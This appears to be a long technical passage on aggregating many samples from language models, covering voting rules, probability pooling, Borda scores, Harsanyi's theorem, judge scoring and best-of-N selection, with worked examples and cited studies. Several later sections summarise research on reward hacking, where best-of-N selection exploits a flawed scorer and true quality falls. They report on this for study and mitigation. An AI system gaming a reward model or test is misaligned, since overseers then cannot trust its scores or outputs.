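In the 3–2–2 split, if every chain for B is more confident than every chain for A, and every chain for A is more confident than every chain for C, then s is 1 for B, 0 for A and −1 for C. The scores are 5.4 for B, 3 for A and 0.7 for C, so B wins. The adjustment is limited, because an answer with more than e² (about 7.4) times as many votes as another always scores higher.

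Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, the method raised accuracy by about 2 points on average over the corresponding voting methods. With 32 samples per problem, Qwen3-8B went from 81.5% to 86.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a gain of between one and two problems out of 30. For three models specialised in mathematics, between 47% and 76% of the errors in plain voting came from questions where no sample had the correct answer, so choosing a different sample could not have fixed them. On the remaining errors, chains for a correct answer usually had higher confidence than chains for a wrong answer with at least as many votes.

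A confidence score can't replace a missing ranking, though, because it doesn't show whether a sample that answered C would have picked A or B next. The comparisons can also form a cycle, even though each chain has a single score. For example, if the chains for A have scores of 2, 4 and 9, those for B 1, 6 and 8, and those for C 3, 5 and 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of nine comparisons. All three then have an s of zero, and the method returns a tie.

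### Asking each sample for a ranking

A more direct remedy is to have every sample rank several answers. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) did this in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, using eight samples per question and three ways of counting. The first, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, passes its votes to the next answer on each ballot, and repeats until one answer has a majority. The other two are the Borda count and a rule that awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

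They illustrate instant-runoff voting with three ballots of ABC, two of BCA and three of CAB. B is eliminated first, its two votes pass to C, and C wins 5–3. They don't mention that these ballots form a majority cycle: A beats B 6–2, B beats C 5–3 and C beats A 5–3. C does not win under the other rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 | 3 | A and C tie |
| Instant runoff, final round | 3 | out | 5 | C |
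| Borda (3, 2, 1 points) | 17 | 15 | 16 | A |
| Reciprocal ranks, summed | 5.17 | 4.50 | 5.00 | A |

None of these rules can be menu-consistent here, because with two options they all reduce to a majority vote. Instant runoff switches from C to B if A is removed, and Borda switches from A to C if B is removed. Ranked ballots give the rule more information, but they don't remove a cycle in the majority preferences, and when there is one, the answer depends on which rule is used.

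On six question-answering datasets, the best of the three rules beat plurality voting by an average of 3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. The three rules usually finished within about a point of one another, so having rankings mattered more than how the program counted them. The gain doesn't seem to come from the change of prompt, because taking the top answer from a single ranked response gave no consistent improvement in a test of one model on two datasets.

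### When removing an option changes the winner

In the seven-sample example, suppose option C becomes unavailable. The system could delete C's two votes, which leaves A ahead 3–2. Or it could query the samples again, in which case both votes for C move to B, and B wins 4–3. Under the second procedure, the system picks A from {A, B, C} but B from {A, B}, so it violates menu consistency.

The two procedures agree if the model follows the choice rule of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which the Luce model of rankings applies to each place in turn. With fixed positive weights v, the probability of choosing option a from a menu M is

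P(a from M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summed over every b in M.

The odds between two options are then v(a)/v(b), whatever else is on the menu. Removing an option redistributes its votes to the others in proportion to the votes they already have. In the example, Luce's rule would split C's two votes 3:2 between A and B, leaving A ahead 4.2 to 2.8.

Under this rule, a plurality vote over enough samples is menu-consistent. The option with the largest weight wins the vote, and it still has the largest weight on any smaller menu that includes it. This option is also the Condorcet winner, because it gets more than half the votes against any single rival.

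A language model that answers in one token might be expected to do this, because the softmax function, which turns the network's score for each token into a probability, has exactly Luce's form, with v equal to e raised to the score. But the weights stay fixed only if removing one option from the prompt leaves the scores of the others unchanged. Nothing guarantees this, because the network calculates every score from the whole prompt, including all the options.

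Near-duplicate options are the classic counterexample to Luce's rule. Suppose a model asked to fix a fault recommends a quick patch in 60% of samples and a rewrite in 40%. Someone then adds a second patch practically identical to the first. If each chain decides between patching and rewriting before it picks a patch, each patch gets 30% and the rewrite becomes the most frequent answer with 40%. The odds of the first patch against the rewrite have gone from 60:40 to 30:40, but under Luce's rule they should not have changed. Applying the rule with the original weights gives a result almost as odd. Each patch would get 37.5% and the rewrite 25%, so adding a duplicate would raise the total share for patching from 60% to 75%.

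Averaging over different kinds of sample can also break the rule. The three rankings in the seven-sample example break it because the samples that rank C first all have the same second choice. The commercial decision model described earlier departed from the rule only slightly on average, but adding a clone changed some of its top choices.

### Deciding which answers are the same

Equivalent answers written differently can split the vote even when the model isn't choosing from a list. If three samples answer "1/2", three answer "0.5" and four answer "2", a program that compares strings returns "2". Converting every number to a standard form fixes this. A paragraph of advice or a piece of code often has no standard form, and almost every sample is unique.

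*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) compares three ways around the problem. The first puts all the responses into a single prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the rest. The second measures how many words the responses share. The third, Oh and Lee's own method, adds a few trained tokens to the end of each response, uses the network's output at those tokens as a summary of the response's meaning, and returns the response whose summary is most similar to the others. It gives extra weight to close matches, because a plain average would favour responses that lie between groups of similar responses.

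They drew ten responses per question and checked how often each method returned one that belonged to the largest group. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Picks from the largest group |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 75% |
| Asking the model | 79% |
| Word overlap | 80% |
| Trained summaries | 93% |

Asking the model to pick the most consistent response was thus barely better than picking at random, so a system that does this may not be taking a plurality vote. On the long-answer tasks, GPT-4.1 determined which response was the most frequent, so even this measure depends on how one model matches responses. Finding the largest group more reliably also improved quality only slightly. Llama's average score on the long-answer tasks was 65.2% with trained summaries and 64.8% when the model itself chose.

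The most frequent answer can depend on how finely a system groups the answers, even when their meanings are undisputed. Suppose a system samples ten reviews of a paper. Four recommend rejection, three recommend acceptance with minor revisions, and three recommend acceptance with major revisions. The system rejects the paper by 4–3–3 if it counts these as three separate answers, but accepts it by 6–4 if it combines the two kinds of acceptance. Neither grouping is wrong, so the designer has to choose one based on the purpose of the decision, preferably before seeing the votes.

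Similarity may not divide the answers into separate groups. If two estimates match whenever they differ by at most 0.5, then 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 doesn't match 10.8. A program that merges answers one at a time could put 10.4 in either group, depending on which pair it compares first, so the same samples could produce different winners.

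## Averaging scores and probabilities instead of counting votes

A vote treats a sample that barely prefers A the same as one that is almost certain of A. Averaging keeps the difference because each sample gives every option a number, and the system returns the option with the highest mean. Ranking options by their means can't produce a cycle, however much the samples conflict, but the result depends on the scale used for the numbers.

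### One number per option

If A's mean score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, because numbers are ordered. Suppose three samples with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB also score the options from 0 to 10.

| Sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ABC) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 (BCA) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 (CAB) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

The head-to-head votes form a cycle, but the mean scores rank B first, A second and C third. Averaging does not remove the disagreement, since two of the three samples score A above B.

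If a judge scores each option in a separate call, removing one option doesn't change the other scores, so the choice is menu-consistent as well as transitive. A judge that sees all the options in one prompt may score A differently once C is removed. Each menu then has its own ranking, and the rankings can conflict. A system that rescores the options for every pair can therefore produce a cycle. Storing the scores and reusing them prevents this, and also stops near-tied options from swapping places when new samples are drawn.

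### Probabilities or log-odds

When the numbers are probabilities, there are two common ways to average them. The linear pool is the ordinary mean. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. With more than two options, it takes the geometric mean of each option's probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here are two cases in which three samples give the probability that A is better than B:

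| Probabilities for A | Vote | Mean probability | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | A, 2–1 | 0.43, so B | 0.39, so B |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.01 | A, 2–1 | 0.54, so A | 0.35, so B |

In the top row, two samples slightly favor A and one strongly favors B, so both averages favor B even though the majority vote is for A. In the bottom row, the averages disagree because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. The two samples for A give odds of 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 when multiplied, but the third gives odds of 99 to 1 against A. With two samples at 0.8, the log-odds mean favors B whenever the third is below 1/17, or about 6%. The ordinary mean stays above one half even if the third is zero.

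The choice of scale can therefore decide the winner. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which average is higher, but switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale can. The median requires only that the values can be put in order. In the bottom row, it is 0.8 on either scale. With two options and an odd number of samples, the median always favours the same option as the vote.

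The vote is therefore a sensible choice when the stated probabilities are unreliable, since one extreme number can't change the result by more than one vote. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) interprets the linear pool as picking one source at random and then drawing from its distribution. This suits cases where one of several lines of reasoning is probably sound but nobody knows which. The logarithmic pool suits cases where a near-certain "no" deserves extra weight, such as when one sample reveals a fatal bug. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the logarithmic pool as pessimistic, even dictatorial, because a single zero rules an option out. This is a serious drawback if a model sometimes writes "0%" without good reason.

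The two pools also react differently to new evidence. Suppose a new fact doubles the odds of A. In the bottom row, updating each sample before taking the ordinary mean gives 60%, while updating the mean itself gives 70%. The logarithmic pool gives 52% in either order. According to *LLM-Prior* (2025), it is the only pooling rule for which the order doesn't matter.

The linear pool has an advantage when options are merged, because its result is the same whether the merging happens before or after averaging. Suppose one sample assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 to two patches and a rewrite, and another assigns 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. The linear pool gives patching a total of 60% in either order. The logarithmic pool gives 60% if the program merges the patches first and 45% if it merges them afterwards. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes this difference correctly, but *Decentralized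 Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) wrongly attributes this consistency to the logarithmic pool.

Averaging the probabilities for each pair of options can still produce a cycle, as it did in Wasson and colleagues' example. Suppose three samples rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and each follows a Bradley–Terry model that gives its first, second and third options scores of 4, 2 and 0. The mean probability is then 59% for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Averaging log-odds avoids this cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two options' scores, so the mean log-odds equal the difference between their mean scores, and such differences can't form a cycle. Here every mean score is 2, so all the pairs tie.

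### Averaging is not adding

If three samples had separate evidence and started from even odds, the program should add their log-odds instead of averaging them. Three probabilities of 0.8 would then give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, while averaging the log-odds would give 80%. Both rules pick the same option, because the sum and mean have the same sign, but the resulting confidence is very different.

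Samples from one model are rarely based on separate evidence. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate regression coefficients from descriptions of the variables. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, paraphrases and the two vendors' models, and the mean of 20 draws was no more accurate than a single draw. Much of the shared error arose because the models reported each variable's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other variables held fixed. Zou and Liu also prove that if all samples share a fixed bias, a rule that adds up their evidence assigns more and more certainty to a wrong value as samples are added.

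Averaging can help more when it combines different models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 1,121 pairs of models on forecasts of real events, excluding the best forecaster in the group from every pair. The ordinary mean matched or beat that forecaster for 6.2% of pairs, and the log-odds mean did so for 4.6%. Fitting the weights of a linear pool to past forecasts raised the figure to 28.1%, so the weights mattered much more than the choice between the two simple means. Fitted weights help little with repeated samples of one prompt, because no draw is systematically better than another.

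### The Borda score

A program can also build one number per option from pairwise choices. With m options, the Borda score of A is

Borda(A) = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ p(A,X), summed over every other option X.

*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains this measure as an option's chance of beating a random competitor. It ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, because each sample gives an option one more point for each option ranked below it.

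In the earlier cyclic case, where p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(A,C) = 0.45, Borda scores give a ranking, but the winner depends on which options are included.

| Options listed | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.475 | A |
| A, C | 0.450 | – | 0.550 | C |
| A, B, C and an exact copy of C | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.483 | B |

The pairwise probabilities are the same in every row. Removing B takes away A's easiest opponent, and adding a copy of C gives B a second easy opponent. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore make any of the three win.

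The Borda winner can also differ from the Condorcet winner, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. If three samples rank ABC and two rank BCA, A beats both rivals 3–2. But B has a higher average score than A, 0.7 to 0.6, because every sample puts B above C. No sample ranks B below second, while two rank A last, so whether choosing B is a fault depends on the purpose.

Many systems implicitly use Borda scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a proof that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. When the data cover all pairs equally, the best fit matches each option's predicted average win rate to its observed one. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted scores and the Borda counts give the same order. A leaderboard or reward model fitted to a judge with cyclic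 preferences will therefore produce a ranking that hides the cycle. If some pairs come up more often than others, the ranking also depends on the mix of opponents. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining the score against opponents drawn from a given distribution.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that when there is no Condorcet winner, always returning the option with the highest Borda score misrepresents the underlying preferences. It describes an alternative that chooses at random, using probabilities that no rival can beat on average. In the cyclic case above, these are 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. A system that uses them treats the cycle fairly but gives different answers to the same question, which many designers wanted to avoid.

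### A cycle that appears only with gambles

Borda scores record how often an option wins but not by how much. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that Borda scores tend to give extreme utilities less weight than averaging the utilities would. This missing information can matter for decisions under uncertainty even when the majority relation looks fine. In the next table, three samples assign utilities to three outcomes. The last column gives the expected utility of a coin flip between A and C.

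| Sample | A | B | C | Flip between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.25 |

Among the sure outcomes, the majority ranks B first, A second and C third, with every pairwise vote 2–1. When the coin flip is added, B still beats A, but A beats the flip (samples 1 and 3) and the flip beats B (samples 1 and 2). The majority preference is now cyclic, even though each sample maximises expected utility and the majority ranking of the three sure outcomes is transitive. A test that offers only sure outcomes would miss this cycle. Most real actions are gambles; a software patch, for example, may or may not work.

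The summed utilities rank B first, then A, then the coin flip between A and C, then C. They can't produce a cycle. The flip always falls halfway between A and C because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Borda scores fail here in a different way. With all four options listed, A, B and the flip tie at 5/9. If the flip is removed, B scores higher than both A and C, the flip's only possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers B to both A and C would also prefer B to a flip between them.

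### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under two conditions, adding up utilities is the only option. Suppose that every sample's preferences over gambles maximise the expected value of some utility function uᵢ. The conditions are that the system also maximises the expected value of some function U, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every sample is. Then there are constants aᵢ and b such that, for every outcome x,

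U(x) = b + Σ aᵢ · uᵢ(x).

The weights aᵢ can all be positive if the system also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one sample does and no sample has the opposite preference.

The proof uses linear algebra. Moving from one gamble to another changes the probabilities of the outcomes by amounts that add up to zero, and the change in each expected utility is a linear function of these amounts. By the indifference condition, any move that leaves every uᵢ's expected value unchanged also leaves U's unchanged. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the others.

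*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Majority voting respects unanimity, so it can differ from a weighted sum only by failing to maximise expected utility, as it does in the coin-flip cycle.

### The dispute over scales

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that multiplying an expected-utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. Doubling the first sample's utilities to 2, 0.8 and 0 therefore keeps its preferences the same, but the sums become 2.5 for A, 2.2 for B and 1 for C, so A wins instead of B.

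Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether utilities can be compared between people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Harsanyi's view with Arrow's 1951 statement that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A common compromise, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, as in the table. This is safe only if the program sets the ends of the scale once. If it rescales for every menu, each sample gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other on a menu of two options, so the sum is a vote count and majority cycles return.

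In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a common unit instead. They treat two utility functions as comparable if the same set of changes to outcomes, such as adding a given amount of some good, always raises both by the same number. For preferences over gambles, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule (which in effect adds logarithms of utilities) are all sums of comparable utilities in different units. Preferences alone don't determine which unit to use, so choosing one still requires a value judgment.

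The problem is probably milder for samples from one model, because a prompt can define the scale. If a rubric reserves 8 out of 10 for "correct, with minor omissions", an 8 is defined the same way in every call, though the model may still apply it differently from one sample to the next. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function fits models' stated prices, so money, though an obvious common unit, is an unreliable one.

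Inferring utilities from repeated choices, as in a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone fit, doesn't put them on a common scale either. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that such models usually fix the size of the noise, because scaling up the utilities has the same effect as shrinking the noise. The fitted utilities are therefore measured in units of noise. For a model that answers in one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles all the log-odds, and so doubles every gap between fitted utilities. If a designer adds up utilities fitted to two models, one run at each temperature, the one run at 0.5 will get twice the influence for no good reason.

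*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes averaging choices instead of utilities. Averaging the choices in samples would avoid comparing utility scales, but the averaged choices can form a majority cycle.

### Using a judge's whole distribution

A judge that writes a score from 1 to 5 discards information before any averaging starts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, September 2025) gives an example in which the judge's next token is "3" with a probability of 62% and "4" with 38%. The judge will most likely write 3, just as it would for an answer that gets a 3 almost every time. The paper's method instead calculates the expected score, about 3.4 here, and asks for scores on a 100-point scale to get finer distinctions.

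For pairwise comparisons, Wang and colleagues' baseline shows each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge adds the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders and returns the most probable verdict. They tested both methods on answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the pairwise verdict for two answers disagreed, and counted a set of five answers as intransitive if it contained a cycle or inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

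| Judge | Score–verdict conflicts, before → after | Intransitive sets of five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The large drop in the last column overstates the improvement. Most of the baseline's violations involved ties, which the baseline records whenever changing the order flips a verdict, so breaking those ties removes many violations almost automatically. However, the new verdicts also matched human-reviewed labels more often for every judge, by 1.2 to 6.9 points.

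TrustJudge still decides each pair separately, so its verdicts are not guaranteed to be transitive, and a few sets still contained intransitive verdicts. Ranking the answers by expected score would remove every cycle, but for Llama-3.1-70B that ranking would contradict the judge's pairwise verdicts on about 15% of pairs. Part of the inconsistency would therefore remain, as disagreement between the two methods rather than among the pairwise verdicts.

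Most of the improvement in the scores comes from using probabilities at all. G-Eval, an older method that also uses them, had already reduced the 70B model's conflicts to 15.8%. Wang and colleagues tested three smaller judges on mathematics questions, and neither method beat the written scores there.

The judge also explains its verdict before giving a score, and a different explanation could change the score probabilities. Averaging expected scores over several samples should therefore still help, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

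### What averaging leaves in place

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how averaging affects errors. They collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each response ended with a probability for every answer. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses and compared the groups. The variance between groups fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

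As with vote shares, more samples shrink only the random part of the error. Let f be the probability that one sample assigns to the right answer, and f̄ its average over all possible samples. The expected squared error is

E[(1 − f)²] = (1 − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²].

The first term of the sum is the squared bias, which stays the same because averaging doesn't change f̄, and the second is the variance. For example, if f is 0.9 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, f̄ is 0.6, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.09. Averaging nine samples cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.25 to 0.17, but no number of samples will bring the error below 0.16.

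Averaging therefore helps most when the variance is large, and in Zou and Liu's regressions it is very small. If errors have equal size and correlation ρ, averaging n draws multiplies the squared error of one draw by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, averaging twenty draws should reduce the squared error by only 1% to 8%, which fits Zou and Liu's finding that averaging did not change accuracy.

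Hägele and colleagues used a second measure of error, based on logarithms, under which the bias fell slightly as the groups grew. They attribute this to a tiny constant they added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Their averaging could also contribute, because they took ordinary means within each group, whereas this measure defines bias with a geometric mean. They caution that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't reset the world and try again.

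The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It rose as models reasoned for longer, and on the hardest questions it often rose with model size. They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent rather than the result of pursuing a stable goal.

Graham and colleagues objected to this measure in October 2026. In the tests of model size, each sample was a single letter, which the calculation treated as a probability of almost exactly 1 for that answer. The geometric mean of such samples puts nearly all its weight on the most frequent letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is close to zero and almost all of the error counts as variance. With g as the share of samples that are correct and m as the share that give the most frequent answer, the measure is approximately

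(1 − m) / (1 − g).

A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while an equally consistent model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The score for a whole benchmark can also rise as a model improves, because questions that a weak model always gets wrong add to the total error but not to the variance.

Graham and colleagues then recalculated the results for three families of open-weight models using four other measures, including how often two sampled answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining errors. The objection doesn't affect the averaging experiment,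 which used stated probabilities and squared error.

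## Letting a scorer pick among many samples

An answer that appears in only one sample out of fifty will lose almost any vote, but a system can still return it if a separate scorer rates it highly. Best-of-N works this way:

1. The program draws N candidate answers from the model, using the same prompt each time.
2. A scorer gives each candidate a number. It may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), a verifier such as a set of software tests, or a language model acting as a judge.
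3. The program returns the candidate with the highest number.

### One fixed number per candidate

Suppose the scorer always gives the same candidate the same number, whatever else is in the batch. Here are two runs of a system that drafts plans for moving a database:

| Run | Candidates and scores | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (7), C (5), D (4) | B |
| 2 | A (8), C (5), D (4) | A |

Someone who saw only the outputs might think the system couldn't decide between A and B. In fact both choices follow the ranking ABCD, and the system returned B in the first run only because the generator hadn't produced A. Fixed scores make the system's choices transitive and menu-consistent, just as stored averages do. (Ties need a fixed rule, since a coin toss would bring the inconsistency back.)

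However erratic the generator is, it determines only which options appear. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of each output. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers share a score, best-of-N returns y with probability

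F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

which is the chance that all N samples score at or below y, minus the chance that all of them score below it. Suppose a model gives the top-scoring answer 10% of the time, a middling one 30% and the lowest-scoring one 60%.

| N | Top answer returned | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| 32 | 97% | 3% | under 0.01% |

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so the quality of its result depends almost entirely on the scorer. A plurality vote over the same samples would pick the lowest-scoring one.

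### Scores that move

A language-model judge may give the same answer a 7 in one call and a 6 in the next. As with averages, storing and reusing the scores keeps this noise from reordering the candidates.

A change of prompt can do more damage, because it can move some scores more than others. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' marks for competition proofs, on a scale from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. When OpenAI's o3 had a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average mark matched the experts' almost exactly. Telling it to apply the scheme strictly lowered its marks by about 0.3 points, and removing both the solution and the scheme raised them by about 0.9.

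Without the documents, o3 overrated weak proofs by 1.7 points on average and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with them. A weak proof scored without the documents could therefore outrank a better one scored with them. Stored scores are only comparable if the program used the same prompt for all of them.

### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

A fixed score can also be wrong, and best-of-N will then make coherent but poor choices. As N grows, the winner is more likely to be a candidate the scorer overrates.

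This doesn't always make the result worse. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate comes from quality and half from noise. In standard deviations of true quality, the winner among 10 candidates scores about 2.2 above average, and its true quality is about 1.1 above average. Among 1,000 candidates, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Adding samples makes the scorer overstate the winner's quality more, but the winner's true quality still rises.

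Drawing more samples can lower quality when the scorer's worst errors are on rare candidates. Suppose 1% of samples are wrong answers that the scorer rates above everything else. The chance that a batch of N samples contains at least one of them is 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 512.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a decline with GPT-3-era models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its verdicts trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. The program picked candidates with a small model, and the large one then judged the winners. The winners' true score followed the curve

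R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the output away from the generator's usual answers. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

They calculated the divergence with a standard formula,

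KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

using natural logarithms. To derive it, let u be the share of ordinary samples that score below a given candidate. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, or log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N. The result is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

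The derivation assumes that candidates never tie or repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long texts, which rarely repeat, the formula is close to exact. It bounds the drift from the generator but not the loss of quality, because without ties a perfect scorer and a useless one produce the same divergence.

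*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality may change: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed a rise followed by a fall on three reasoning benchmarks, using a small Llama model as the generator and a small reward model as the scorer. They also tested a correction. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, treated a large error as a sign of an unusual answer, and subtracted a penalty from that answer's score.

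| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the last two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalised score is still one fixed number per candidate, so the penalty doesn't make the choices less coherent.

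Over-optimisation can worsen results on some tasks while the average improves. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot controller sample up to 75 short action sequences at each step and scored them with a simulator containing deliberate errors. Across 60 tasks, the rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. But in one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, chosen because it showed the problem clearly, safe completion fell from 34% to 14% as the number of samples rose from 30 to 50.

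Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing a sample at random, with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. For one type of simulator error, this raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The rule has the same form as Luce's, so its choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. However, the system may return different answers from the same batch.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

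Some scorers compare two candidates and pick the better one, because a flaw is often easier to spot next to a correct version. Because these scorers compare pairs instead of giving each candidate a number, their choices can form cycles, as the triad counts for language-model judges showed.

A knockout pairs off the candidates, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so N candidates take N − 1 comparisons. A round robin compares every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, and usually returns the candidate with the most wins. For 8 candidates, a knockout takes 7 comparisons and a round robin takes 28. For 64, they take 63 and 2,016.

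If one candidate beats all the others, both methods return it. Otherwise the winner can depend on the bracket, as it did with three options. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat a fourth candidate, D, added so that no one sits out a round.

| First-round matches | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A–B | A |
| B–D and C–A | B–C | B |
| C–D and A–B | C–A | C |

Whichever candidate meets D in the first round wins. If the program draws the bracket at random, A, B and C each win a third of the time, even though the candidates and verdicts stay the same. The round robin gives A, B and C two wins each, which reveals the cycle but leaves a tie to break. The knockout at least can never return D here, because D beats no one.

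### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Ranking candidates by how often they beat one fixed baseline takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by their answers to a set of instructions, uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. Each model gets a single win rate, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, but a different baseline may produce a different ranking.

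In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM judge's preferences are transitive, using 20 models. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers from four sets of three models, its preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23%. Asking the judge to reason first reduced its position bias but made intransitive preferences more common.

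There were no cycles among the models when results were averaged over all the instructions. Even so, when each of the 20 models was used in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all the resulting lists. On average, 61% kept the same rank between any two lists.

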